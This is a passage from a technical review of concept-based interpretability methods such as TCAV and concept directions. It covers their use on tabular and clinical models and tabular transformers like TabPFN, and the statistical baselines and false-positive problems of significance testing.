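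Satisfying demographic parity is also different from not using sex. A model without access to sex can violate parity because women in the data work fewer paid hours, and a model can use sex to compensate for that difference and satisfy parity.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Mincu and colleagues had dealt with part of the base-rate problem two years earlier. They studied a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's record hour by hour and carries information from each hour to the next. It predicted whether an intensive care patient would develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public hospital dataset, and had 70,770 features per hour. The network had an AUROC of 0.798, a measure of ranking quality for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

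Each patient has one activation per hour and layer, so the researchers had to choose which to use. They tried the activation at the end of a time window, all activations within the window, and the change in activation from the window's start to its end. Using all activations in the window generalised best to other hours. They also distinguished how closely a patient's activation lines up with the concept direction from how strongly the prediction responds to a step along it, noting that a concept can be present in a patient without affecting the prediction.

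A test on artificial data supports that distinction. Mincu and colleagues generated 10,000 time series with two concepts, each controlling one label and a different five of the ten features. They trained one network to predict both labels, and classifiers could find both concepts in its activations. The output for the second label responded to the second concept, but its sensitivity to the first stayed close to zero. The XOR study doesn't include this check of a concept that is readable from the activations but irrelevant to the output. However, the two concepts were unrelated, so the test doesn't cover the correlated concepts typical of real tables.

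The researchers defined four concepts for the hospital data. The first, kidney injury itself, was deliberately circular. They compared 161 stays in which patients went from normal kidney function to moderate injury against stays with no injury, and the sensitivities were positive throughout.

The second concept was the use of NSAIDs, anti-inflammatory drugs that can damage the kidneys. Only patients in the concept group had received an NSAID, but every patient in both groups later developed kidney injury. Mincu and colleagues explain that without this control, a higher rate of injury among NSAID patients could have distorted the comparison. In the notation used for Adult, they set $\delta$ to zero. They also matched patients on characteristics such as age, length of stay and whether they died in hospital.

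With those controls in place, the effect of NSAIDs on the predictions was small and less clear. The researchers suggest that either the direction represents the drugs poorly or the drugs only slightly influence the network. The third concept, antibiotics, served as a sign of infection, and the patient selection was similar. Its classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the layer, significantly more often than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The direction did influence the predictions. This is probably the hardest of the real-data results in these four studies to explain by base rates. But patients on antibiotics differ from other patients with kidney injury in many ways, including the infections that led to the prescription, and matching on a few characteristics can't remove all those differences.

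An analyst could apply the same design to Adult by choosing people with and without doctorates so that both groups have the same share of high earners and similar ages, occupations and working hours. The "doctorate" direction would then contain less of the income direction. If its score stayed high, correlation with income would be a weaker explanation for the score.

### Concepts that the model never receives

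The fourth concept in the hospital study was sex, which was not among the network's inputs, much like a sensitive column deleted from a table. None of the classifiers for sex reached significance, and their balanced accuracies ranged from 47% to 59%. The network also predicted about equally well for women and men, with AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.845.

Mincu and colleagues warn against concluding that the network ignored sex. The patients may have been too varied, or the time window may have missed the hours in which the sexes differed. The researchers also warn that an analyst who keeps adjusting the examples until a concept becomes significant may only be confirming a prior belief. Fixing the rules for choosing examples before looking at any scores would reduce that risk.

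Bai and colleagues also used concepts from outside the inputs. Their model predicts whether a heart-attack patient will die, using 112 columns of medical history and admission measurements. For each of 11 complications, a separate model predicts the complication from the same columns. If $f$ is the output for death and $g$ the predicted complication, the score for one patient is

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert^2}$$

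The formula gives the change in the death output per unit rise in the predicted complication, using the shortest small step that produces the rise. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, the concept doesn't need to correspond to a single direction across all patients. When $g$ is linear, the score has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity, but dividing by the squared length changes its size.

An example from *Concept Gradient* shows why scaling can matter. Let the output be $y = 10h_0 + h_1$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are activations, and let the concepts be $c_0 = 100h_0$ and $c_1 = h_1$. Then $y = 0.1c_0 + c_1$, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. Ordinary sensitivities, which use directions of length 1, are 10 and 1, so they rank the first concept higher. Concept Gradient gives 0.1 and 1. Pendyala and Choi's mean sensitivities can have the same problem because they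 also compare sizes across concepts. Bai and colleagues found that the choice of scaling made hardly any difference in an image network trained on birds, but they didn't run that comparison on the heart-attack table.

The heart-attack scores ranged from 3.466 for a further heart attack to −1.404 for chest pain after the first one. Chronic heart failure scored 3.265, atrial fibrillation 2.285, rupture of the heart muscle 1.617 and fluid in the lungs 1.505. The other five complications with positive scores were all below 1. The researchers compared each score with a statement from the medical literature and judged that the two largely agreed.

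The scores agree only loosely with the quoted medical sources. Rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal according to one source, scores lower than atrial fibrillation, which according to another raises the risk of death by a factor of 1.5 in men and 1.9 in women. The quoted figures also mix yearly death rates, in-hospital death rates and relative risks, so they don't provide a ranking to test the scores against. Even a close match would be weak evidence for the method, as with the image scores that agreed with common sense.

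It is also unclear what these scores mean, because the death model never receives the complication itself, only information that might predict it. If old age raises the risk of both heart failure and death, a step towards "heart failure" will include a step towards old age, and the death output will rise even if the model has learned nothing specific about heart failure. In that case, the score measures how much the two models depend on the same columns.

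Another of Bai and colleagues' examples shows that scores for overlapping concepts can depend heavily on whether the concepts are scored separately or together. In the example, $y = x_0 + x_1$, and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Scored separately, each concept gets about 1. Scored together, $c_0$ gets −9 and $c_1$ gets 10, because $y = -9c_0 + 10c_1$. Both results are valid, since separate scoring lets the other concept change as well, while joint scoring holds it fixed. Bai and colleagues prefer separate scores because these agreed better with human labels in their bird experiments. However, those labels record which features a bird has, so agreement with them doesn't show which features the network uses.

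### Counting patients inside a concept's region

Crabbé and van der Schaar raise a different objection to concept directions, which is that examples of a concept may form several separate clusters in activation space. For example, "financially stretched" might cover both young renters and retired people with large debts, and there may be no single direction that leads from everyone else towards both groups. They therefore represent a concept as a region instead of a direction. The classifier that defines the region has a curved boundary, so the region can have several parts.

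Their tabular test uses records from SEER, a US cancer registry, of 171,942 men diagnosed with prostate cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. A multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, predicts whether a man died of the disease. Its inputs are his age, a blood test, the stage of the tumour and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope. Doctors combine the Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5. A total of 6 or less gives grade 1. A total of 7 gives grade 2 if the scores are 3 then 4, and grade 3 if they are 4 then 3. A total of 8 gives grade 4, and 9 or more gives grade 5. The network receives the two scores but not the grade.

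For each grade, the researchers took 250 men with it and 250 without, and trained a classifier on the activations of the last hidden layer. On 100 further men per grade, the classifiers were 90% to 100% accurate. Here the researchers used a straight boundary, so the SEER result doesn't test the advantage of curved regions. They then calculated what they call the TCAR score, the fraction of a class whose activations lie in the concept's region $H_C$:

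$$\mathrm{TCAR}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : f_l(x) \in H_C\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Higher grades went with higher mortality, as doctors would expect. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had learned the grading system by itself.

The TCAR score is not a sensitivity, despite the similar name, because its formula has no gradient and doesn't involve the prediction head. Replacing the trained head with random weights would leave every TCAR score unchanged. With a perfect classifier, the score for grade 5 among men who died is the share of those men who had grade 5, which anyone could count in the registry without training a network.

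The paper also compares TCAR with TCAV on images and heartbeat recordings, by correlating each score with the true share of a class that has the concept. TCAR's correlations were 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. But TCAR is built to estimate that share, whereas TCAV is meant to measure a concept's effect on the output. Every member of a class could have a concept that doesn't affect the network's output, and a good sensitivity score would then differ from the true share.

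The SEER result is therefore evidence that the perceptron's activations separate the grades well enough for a linear classifier to recover them. Since the grade is a simple function of two inputs, some of that separation may have existed before training. Fitting the same classifiers to the raw inputs, or to the activations of an untrained network, would show how much training contributed.

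## Do tabular transformers represent concepts as directions?

A concept score uses one direction for every row of a class, which makes sense only if the concept corresponds to roughly the same direction in all those rows' activations. If so, a linear probe should be able to detect the concept from the activations, and a step along the direction should affect the output similarly for each row.

The nearest published use of TCAV on a transformer is *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model* (Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, 2023), which applied it to BENDR, a model for EEG, the electrical activity that electrodes pick up on the scalp. BENDR consists of convolutions, which summarise short stretches of the signal, followed by a transformer, but the researchers tested a version that replaces the transformer with a small classifier. It told left from right fist movements with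 a balanced accuracy of 0.83, and seizures from other recordings with 0.73. For left fist movements, unusual activity in the right hemisphere's sensory and motor region had significantly positive scores at all five points tested, while the primary visual cortex was significant at none. Two types of epileptic discharge scored high for seizures at nearly every point. These results are sensible for a convolutional network, but they don't show whether TCAV works on attention layers.

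The best evidence on tabular transformers comes from 2026 studies that probe tabular foundation models, search their individual neurons, or intervene on their activations. None of these studies examines FT-Transformer or TabPFN-3.5.

### Reading arithmetic from TabPFN v2

Gupta and colleagues trained probes on TabPFN v2 using artificial tables generated from known formulas. When the target was $z = a \cdot b + c$, a linear probe recovered the product $a \cdot b$ well from the middle layers and less well from later ones. This is more informative than recovering cancer grades from the prostate cancer network, because the product isn't a linear function of the inputs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent and average zero, the best linear prediction of $a \cdot b$ from them is a constant. The layers before the probe must therefore have computed something close to the product. A comparison with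 an untrained copy of the model would still be worthwhile, as it would for the cancer grades.

Gupta and colleagues could also read the inputs and their product from the answer token alone, with high accuracy by layer 5. They could read the final answer there too, but applying the model's output step to the intermediate activations, a technique known as the logit lens, gave the right answer only from about layer 8. Larger probes did worse than linear ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the model encodes these quantities linearly. They may be right, but a larger probe can also do worse because it overfits.

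Their other experiment is more relevant to whether directions are stable. The target was $z = \alpha x + \beta y$, and the probe had to recover the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers first gave TabPFN many datasets with different coefficients, each in a separate context. The probe failed on the pooled activations. When they merged the datasets into one table and added a column identifying each row's pair of coefficients, the probe worked well on new rows, even though it didn't receive the added column's token. Gupta and colleagues conclude that TabPFN encodes the coefficients differently in each context.

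The two setups are not quite comparable. In the merged table, as the paper acknowledges, the probe may have detected which dataset a row came from instead of that dataset's coefficients. In the pooled version, the probe's input was all of a dataset's activations concatenated, which would be 19,200 numbers even with only 100 rows and one 192-number token per row. A linear probe with more inputs than training examples can usually fit its training data perfectly, but this one did poorly even on the training data, so part of the problem may be how the researchers trained it.

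A regression coefficient is also a property of a whole task, whereas "holds a doctorate" is a property of one row. Nobody appears to have published the direct test, which would involve fitting a direction for a row-level concept under one context and using it under another.

### Neurons for single diagnoses

In this literature, a neuron is one entry of an activation. It corresponds to the simplest kind of direction, a vector with a 1 in that position and zeros everywhere else. If a concept had its own neuron, an analyst could use that entry instead of fitting a direction.

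Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for such neurons in TabPFN 2.0.9, which has 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in total. The model made four predictions about emergency department patients, and the concepts were the patients' diagnostic codes. For each code, the researchers ranked all neurons by mutual information, a measure of how much a neuron's value reveals about the diagnosis. A neuron's surprisal for a code is

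$$-\log\left(\frac{\text{number of neurons that rank at least as high}}{2304}\right)$$

and its selectivity is its surprisal for that code divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the neuron responds to one diagnosis only. Most neurons were not selective. The table gives the pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity for each prediction.

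| Prediction | Diagnosis | Layer | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 12 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 8 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 9 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The 0.73 is easy to overrate because both measures depend on ranks and don't measure how strong the association is. The intensive care neuron's surprisal of 6.13 means it ranked about fifth of 2,304 neurons for congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner mention that some pairs reached the maximum surprisal of 7.74, but some neuron has to rank first for every concept, even a meaningless one.

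Transport accidents appear three times in the table, each time with a different neuron in a different layer. The weights were the same, and only the context and the prediction task differed. This is consistent with the context affecting where the model represents a concept, but the evidence is weak because two of the three results are not statistically significant.

The follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), turned the search into an interactive tool with better statistics. The tool uses the mutual information itself instead of a rank, and it estimates chance levels by shuffling the diagnoses among patients. The model had 24 layers, which matches the classifier of TabPFN-2.5, and the contexts ranged from 352 to 7,512 patients. Fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly associated with a diagnosis and selective for it. For intensive care, the leading concepts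 were now mental disorders and depressive episodes, and congenital malformations did not appear. These results don't confirm the earlier pairs, but they aren't a failed replication either, because the model, the measure and the list of diagnoses had all changed.

The rarity of selective neurons is only weak evidence against concept directions, because a direction can combine all 192 entries. A network with more concepts than neurons also has to spread concepts across neurons. Both studies measure only association, not effects on the prediction.

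### Patching and a failed attempt at steering

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) intervened on the activations directly. (Its lead author is not the probing study's lead author, who has the same surname.) The study used the regression version of TabPFN-2.5. Each of the model's 18 layers has three attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel) for exchanging information between columns. One of the study's two artificial tables again had the target $a \cdot b + c$. The other had 50 columns, and its target was the square of their sum.

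In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copies some activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the clean output is restored. Copying all the activations at any single layer restored about 100% of the clean output. This would happen in any network of this kind, because the later layers receive no other input, so the result doesn't support the researchers' interpretation that the model distributes information widely.

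On the multiplication table, removing head 2 at layer 0 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of either other head. On the 50-column table, removing head 2 again had the largest effect, 0.074 standard deviations, but at layer 16, and the effect was two to three times as large as the others'. So even in a model with fixed weights, the layer where a component matters most can depend on the table. A layer chosen for a concept score on one dataset may not be the right one for another.

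The paper also reports an attempt at steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Steering resembles a concept score with a large step instead of a tiny one, so a failure could count against concept directions in general. The researchers computed

$$\delta = \text{mean activation with } b \text{ as drawn} - \text{mean activation with } b = 0$$

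at layer 0, using 512 rows. Setting $b$ to zero reduces the target from $a \cdot b + c$ to $c$, so $\delta$ was supposed to represent multiplication. They added multiples of $\delta$, from 0 to 10 times, and tested the effect on 256 other rows. The error improved by 0.0%. The direction was not just noise, since a version computed from separate rows had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* attributes the failure to in-context learning: the model works out the task afresh from each context, so it has no fixed "multiplication" direction for anyone to add.

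There is a simpler explanation for much of this result. The values of $b$ were drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, so $b$ has the same average in both groups, and any part of the activation that is linear in $b$ nearly cancels out of $\delta$. The paper does report that averaging shrank the difference about 300-fold. A shared vector also can't supply the missing product, which is positive for some rows and negative for others. If steering shifts every prediction by the same amount $k$, starting from the prediction $c$, the mean squared error is

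$$\mathbb{E}\big[(ab - k)^2\big] = 1 + k^2$$

for independent standard normal $a$ and $b$, and the best choice is $k = 0$. We would therefore expect this kind of steering to fail in an FT-Transformer as well, where no context is involved.

Random and shuffled vectors had no effect either, which suggests that the output barely responds to shared shifts of that size at layer 0, whatever their direction. The researchers call the finding preliminary, as it comes from one task and one way of computing the direction. A more relevant test for concept scores would use a property that rows either have or lack, such as $a > 1$, and a later layer where a probe can detect it. Until someone runs such a test, the steering result is weak evidence about concepts like "doctorate".

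### Does a direction carry over between layers?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) compared TabPFN v2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the class. For TabPFN v2, the probe's average accuracy stayed near chance through most layers, then jumped from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. For TabICLv2, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 0.824 after the first in-context layer, close to the full model's 0.864.

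Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, trained a separate output step for each layer of six models, including TabPFN v2. Across 49 binary classification tasks, they found good predictions in early layers of every model. Their result for TabPFN v2 seems to conflict with that of Biloš and colleagues, possibly because Biloš and colleagues trained their probes on context rows and tested them on new rows. Only context rows come with labels, so a direction that separates the classes among them may not separate new rows until late in the network. Rezaei Balef and colleagues avoided this problem in their own probing experiment by training on new rows only. If this explanation is right, it is one more reason to fit concept directions on new rows.

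Biloš and colleagues also disabled parts of the models to find out what the probes depended on. In TabICLv2, they disabled the block that compresses columns into row vectors. A probe trained on the intact model then scored 0.555, down from 0.812, while a probe retrained on the damaged model's activations scored 0.752. Most of the information about the class was still there, but no longer along the old direction. Disabling part of TabPFN v2's first block lowered the old probe's score by 37.6 percentage points, although a retrained probe still did better than chance. This damage was far more drastic than an ordinary change of context, but it shows that a direction can fail while the information remains. An analyst should therefore refit the probe before concluding that the information is gone.

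Directions seem to carry over fairly well between neighbouring layers of an intact model. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that a probe trained at one layer works better on later layers than on earlier ones, as if each layer kept most of what came before and added to it. Skipping a middle or late layer often made little difference to accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt replaced up to about 94% of a model's blocks with a linear map and reported that performance held up across 15 benchmarks.

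If the layers between two points really acted as a linear map, the choice between those points would hardly matter for one kind of concept score. Suppose the later activation is $a' = Ma + c$, with the same $M$ and $c$ for every row, and let $g'$ be the gradient at the later point. The gradient at the earlier point is then $M^\top g'$, and the difference of means turns into $M(\mu_P - \mu_N)$, so

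$$g' \cdot M(\mu_P - \mu_N) = (M^\top g') \cdot (\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

The sensitivity to an unscaled difference-of-means direction is the same at both points. Classifier directions don't have this property in general, because a classifier's weights transform differently from the means. The calculation also assumes more than the experiment established, because a linear map can preserve accuracy without preserving each row's gradient.

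In the most recent of these studies, *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about redundancy. They examined all 24 in-context layers of TabPFN-3 on 272 datasets. With a readout fitted to each layer, accuracy on 72 of the tasks rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23. The predicted class had settled by layer 9 for 72.2% of the new rows, but these rows' activations kept changing afterwards. The activations first spread out over more dimensions, then stayed fairly similar through the middle layers, and contracted sharply near the output while the classes moved apart. Repeating a single block or changing the order of the layers lowered accuracy on average.

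This makes the middle layers of TabPFN-3 the most likely place to find a concept direction that holds over several layers. Near the output, the contraction could worsen the base-rate problem from the income example. If class differences grow while everything else shrinks, the direction for any concept correlated with income will point more and more along the income direction. Gong and colleagues did not measure concepts, so this remains a prediction.

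### What the context changes

In an in-context model, unlike in FT-Transformer, a new row's activation also depends on the labelled rows. Aßmann's *Row-Attention Extracts, Column-Attention Projects* examines how this happens in ConTextTab, which uses one token per cell. The task was to classify points on a plane by which side of a straight line they fall on. In the first layer, attention across rows computed the line's orientation and position from the labelled points. Attention across columns then gradually computed which side of the line a new point was on, and the last three of the twelve layers accounted for 0.588 of the causal weight.

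A small calculation based on this picture shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer's activation is the single number $s = n \cdot x - \theta$, where $x$ holds a row's education and working hours on a standard scale, and the model derives $n$ and $\theta$ from the context. The logit rises with $s$. The concept adds 1 to education and leaves working hours unchanged.

- Under context A, $n = (0.8, 0.6)$. The concept raises $s$ by 0.8, so the concept direction is $+1$ and the TCAV score is 1.
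- Under context B, $n = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The concept lowers $s$ by 0.6, so the direction is $-1$ and the score is 0.

Both scores are correct because education has opposite effects in the two contexts. But if the analyst fits the direction under A and computes the gradients under B, the score is 1, which is wrong because it mixes the two contexts and describes neither.

Two samples from the same census should differ much less than A and B do, but how much less has to be measured, and small changes can have indirect effects. *The Standardization Trap* (Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan, 2026) tested whether a context label only contributes its own value to a prediction or also changes how much the other labels count. In all five public models evaluated, it also changed how much the other labels counted, mostly through the attention weights. Randomly initialised copies showed far less of this interaction,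 so it comes largely from training.

Preprocessing adds another link between rows. In regression, the software rescales the labels to a fixed mean and spread before passing them to the model. The labels 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the third label changes from 3 to 6, the first label is still 1, but its rescaled value becomes about −0.93. An analyst who replaces even one labelled row should therefore recompute both the direction and the gradients.

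Nguyen and colleagues also point out that, because of this rescaling, ordinary derivatives with respect to the labels partly reflect inputs the model can never receive, and they correct for this in their tests. Concept sensitivities may have a similar weakness, since a step along a concept direction can lead to an activation that no real row would produce.

A new row's activation, $f_l(x; D, \pi, T)$, depends on the labelled context $D$, the column order $\pi$ and the preprocessing $T$. The concept examples and the rows being scored must share all three, as well as the layer, the token and the model version. An ensemble member is one choice of $\pi$ and $T$, so using the same member fixes both as long as the context stays the same.

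| Hold fixed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Context rows and their labels | They help set every new row's activation and gradient |
| Role of the example rows | Context rows contain their own labels, so examples and scored rows should both enter as new rows |
| Column order | Biloš and colleagues found that reordering columns can change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points |
| Preprocessing | It decides which columns exist and which ones share a token |
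| Ensemble member | Each member may use a different column order or preprocessing, so pooling members mixes several sets of activations |

According to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, the default regression pipeline for TabPFN-2.5 turns $d$ columns into $2d + 1$ by adding a transformed copy of each column and one column that fingerprints the row. The model then puts every three consecutive columns into one token. For the multiplication table, this gives seven columns in groups of three, three and one. Six of them derive from $a$, $b$ and $c$, so no arrangement can give each input its own token. The paper still labels the three tokens "a", "b" and "c" in its patching results, which makes the results for individual tokens hard to interpret. The results for whole attention heads don't depend on the labels.

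A score computed with everything held fixed applies to only one context. To make a claim about census data in general, an analyst would need to draw several contexts, refit the direction in each and compare the scores. Comparing the direction vectors could mislead, because the model might encode a doctorate along different directions in two contexts while its predictions respond to it in the same way.

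## What do random directions show?

A direction fitted to rows with nothing in common still has a TCAV score, and that score can be high. A score of 0.8 for "doctorate" is therefore hard to interpret without a null baseline, which consists of the scores of meaningless directions in the same model, at the same layer and for the same class. The attempt to steer TabPFN-2.5 failed, but random and shuffled vectors had no effect there either. Without that comparison, the failure might have looked like evidence against concept directions.

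### Every direction in the four-activation example

The example worked by hand earlier has a layer of only two numbers, so we can check every possible direction. The gradients of its four inputs are (2, −1), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the concept direction (0.6, 0.8) has a TCAV score of 0.5. Write any direction as $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and turn $\theta$ through a full circle:

| Angle $\theta$ | Inputs with positive sensitivity | TCAV score |
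|---|---|---|
| 0° to 63.4° | First and second | 0.5 |
| 63.4° to 90° | Second | 0.25 |
| 90° to 180° | None | 0 |
| 180° to 243.4° | Third | 0.25 |
| 243.4° to 270° | First and third | 0.5 |
| 270° to 360° | First, second and third | 0.75 |

Each of the four possible scores covers a total of 90 degrees of directions, so a random direction gets 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 with equal probability. The mean score for random directions is 0.375, and half of them score at least 0.5. The concept's score is therefore above average but not unusual. Its mean sensitivity of 0.2 isn't unusual either, since about 44% of random directions have a mean sensitivity at least that high.

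The null mean is below 0.5 because the fourth input has a zero gradient and can never count as positive. In general, if $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely and a share $z$ of the inputs have zero gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TCAV}] = \frac{1 - z}{2}$$

Researchers often assume a score of 0.5 for random directions. In the EEG study, Madsen and colleagues' null hypothesis was that half the examples have positive sensitivity. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which describes a method for image networks, gives 0.5 as the expected score for random image patches. Wenkmann and Garreau mark the same value as the chance level for a small network trained on the Adult dataset.

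In a wide layer, 0.5 is usually close enough to the average score of random directions. The gradient at an FT-Transformer's head is exactly zero only if the ReLU sets every entry to zero, which is unlikely when there are a hundred or more entries. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) avoid assuming 0.5 by using the average score of random directions as their reference point, which they say is often very close to 0.5.

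The spread of the random scores matters more than their average. If random directions regularly score 0.2 or 0.9, a concept's score of 0.8 is unremarkable. At a linear head, the spread is as wide as possible because every direction scores exactly 0 or 1.

### Four kinds of random direction

| Baseline | How to make one direction | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | Draw two random sets of rows and fit a direction between them | Whether the concept's examples produce a more extreme score than arbitrary rows |
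| Random unit vectors | Draw every entry from a normal distribution and scale the vector to length 1 | Whether the output responds more to the concept than to an arbitrary direction in the whole space |
| Shuffled labels | Keep the same example rows, reassign the concept labels at random and refit | Whether it matters which of these rows have the concept |
| Matched covariance | Draw two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations, and subtract one from the other | Whether the output responds more to the concept than to typical variation in the activations |

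People usually associate the 2018 method with a baseline of random sets. Kim and colleagues state their null hypothesis as a score of 0.5, but Nicolson and colleagues describe the test as a comparison with scores from random data. In their own version, Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 directions for each concept, using the same concept examples but a different random set each time. They then fit random directions to pairs of random sets. Only 30 sets are needed to make 435 pairs, but the resulting directions are not independent. If they are computed as differences of means, all 435 lie in a space of at most 29 dimensions.

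Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, proposed shuffling the labels. Mincu and colleagues had also shuffled labels in the hospital study, but they did it to judge how accurate their classifiers were.

Random sets and shuffled labels can give different baselines. Suppose the examples of "doctorate" are mostly professors and physicians. Two random sets drawn from the whole table will contain few of either. Shuffling the labels puts many of them in both groups, so the random directions reflect differences among the labeled rows.

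An analyst can also use other real concepts as the baseline. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026) does this for regions of the human brain, comparing a region's score for its target concept with its scores for other concepts. For the income model, the analyst would compare "doctorate" with concepts like "married" or "self-employed". This baseline could be harder to beat, because many of those concepts also correlate with income.

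### Why random unit vectors are easy to beat

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives the standard recipe for a random unit vector in a space of $d$ dimensions:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d), \qquad v = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The cosine between a random unit vector with $d$ entries and any fixed gradient has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. A TabPFN v2 token has 192 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.07. Sensitivity is the length of the gradient times this cosine, so it is usually small for random unit vectors.

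But activations rarely vary equally in every dimension. As an extreme case, suppose they vary equally in 10 of the 192 dimensions and not at all in the others, and that the gradient lies within those 10. Any difference in activations between two groups of rows must also lie within them, so even a meaningless difference has a typical cosine with the gradient of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.3 is then more than four standard deviations from zero under the unit-vector baseline, but less than one when compared with other differences between rows.

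Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found the same kind of discrepancy in a small language model. They pushed activations in a middle layer along different directions and measured how much the next-word predictions changed. Random directions that matched the covariance of real activations had a larger effect than random unit vectors. Subtracting one real activation from another worked about as well as drawing these artificial directions, so an analyst working with tabular data could skip estimating the covariance and use the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen rows.

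The choice of baseline also changed a published conclusion. Earlier work replaced GPT-2's activations with approximations from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a learned dictionary of directions. The approximation errors changed the predictions far more than random errors of the same size, which one researcher called pathological. Most of this difference disappeared when Lee and Heimersheim compared the errors with matched directions. They tested finite steps in one language model, so the size of the effect in a tabular transformer is unknown.

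Lee and Heimersheim also warn against using a direction from the activation under test towards another activation. Such directions partly remove the original activation, and they changed GPT-2's output more than the other directions did. If a direction is computed by subtracting one activation from another, both should therefore come from rows other than the one under test.

For differences of means, random sets give nearly the right covariance automatically. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations across the table, then for two independent random sets

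$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu_P - \mu_N) = \left(\frac{1}{|P|} + \frac{1}{|N|}\right)\Sigma$$

The set sizes change only the length, which the analyst scales to 1. With reasonably large sets, directions from random sets therefore have almost the same distribution as directions drawn with matched covariance.

Fisher's discriminant, a classifier, multiplies the difference of means by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so its random directions have a covariance proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ and tend to lie along the dimensions in which activations vary least. A penalty on the classifier's weights moves these directions back towards the difference of means. An analyst who fits the concept with a classifier should therefore fit the random directions with the same classifier and settings.

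The problem with cosines most directly affects the mean sensitivity, because the TCAV score ignores the size of each sensitivity. But if the gradients of different rows agree in sign along the dimensions where activations vary and disagree elsewhere, unit vectors also give the wrong spread for the TCAV score.

### The t-test and the number of runs

In the usual test, the analyst fits the concept direction $s$ times, each time with a new random comparison set, and computes

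$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{\mathrm{sd}/\sqrt{s}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the mean of the $s$ TCAV scores and sd is their standard deviation. The trouble is that the analyst chooses $s$. Suppose the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation 0.05. With 10 runs, $t$ is 1.3, which is not significant. With 100 runs it is 4.0, which is highly significant, and with the 500 runs typical of the original paper it is 8.9. The concept has not changed, and 0.52 is still barely different from 0.5.

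A less obvious problem is that every run uses the same concept examples. If someone picks the set $P$ at random, it represents no concept, but its average activation will still differ a little from the table's by chance. This difference goes into all $s$ directions, so the scores can be consistent across runs without meaning anything.

A simple case, worked out here, shows how bad this can get. Use differences of means, make $P$ and $N$ equally large, and suppose that every high earner has the same gradient, so that each run scores 0 or 1. The accidental differences in $P$ and $N$ then contribute equally to the variance of the sensitivity. It follows that, for a random $P$, the average score over very many runs is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. At the 5% level, the t-test would call this meaningless set significant with the following probabilities:

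| Runs | Probability of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 500 | 91% |

A sound test would give a rate of 5% in every row. Gradients usually vary between rows, so the rates for a real layer will differ, but extra runs cannot remove an error that all the runs share.

Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with the random ones using Welch's t-test, which allows the two samples to have different variances. This corrects the reference value if the null mean isn't 0.5. However, the test still compares two averages, so it has the same problem when $P$ is fixed and the number of runs grows. Their stricter threshold of 0.01 helps only a little.

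Pfau and colleagues measured false positives in GoogLeNet using concepts and classes that looked unrelated. They paired colour with aprons and texture with great white sharks. The original TCAV test found a significant effect at every layer they tried. Their own score, RCAV, is based on whether the predicted probability rises after a step of fixed size along the concept direction. For the sharks, they also swapped the tests around.

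| Test, before correction for multiple testing | False positives, RCAV score | False positives, TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |
| Random unit vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

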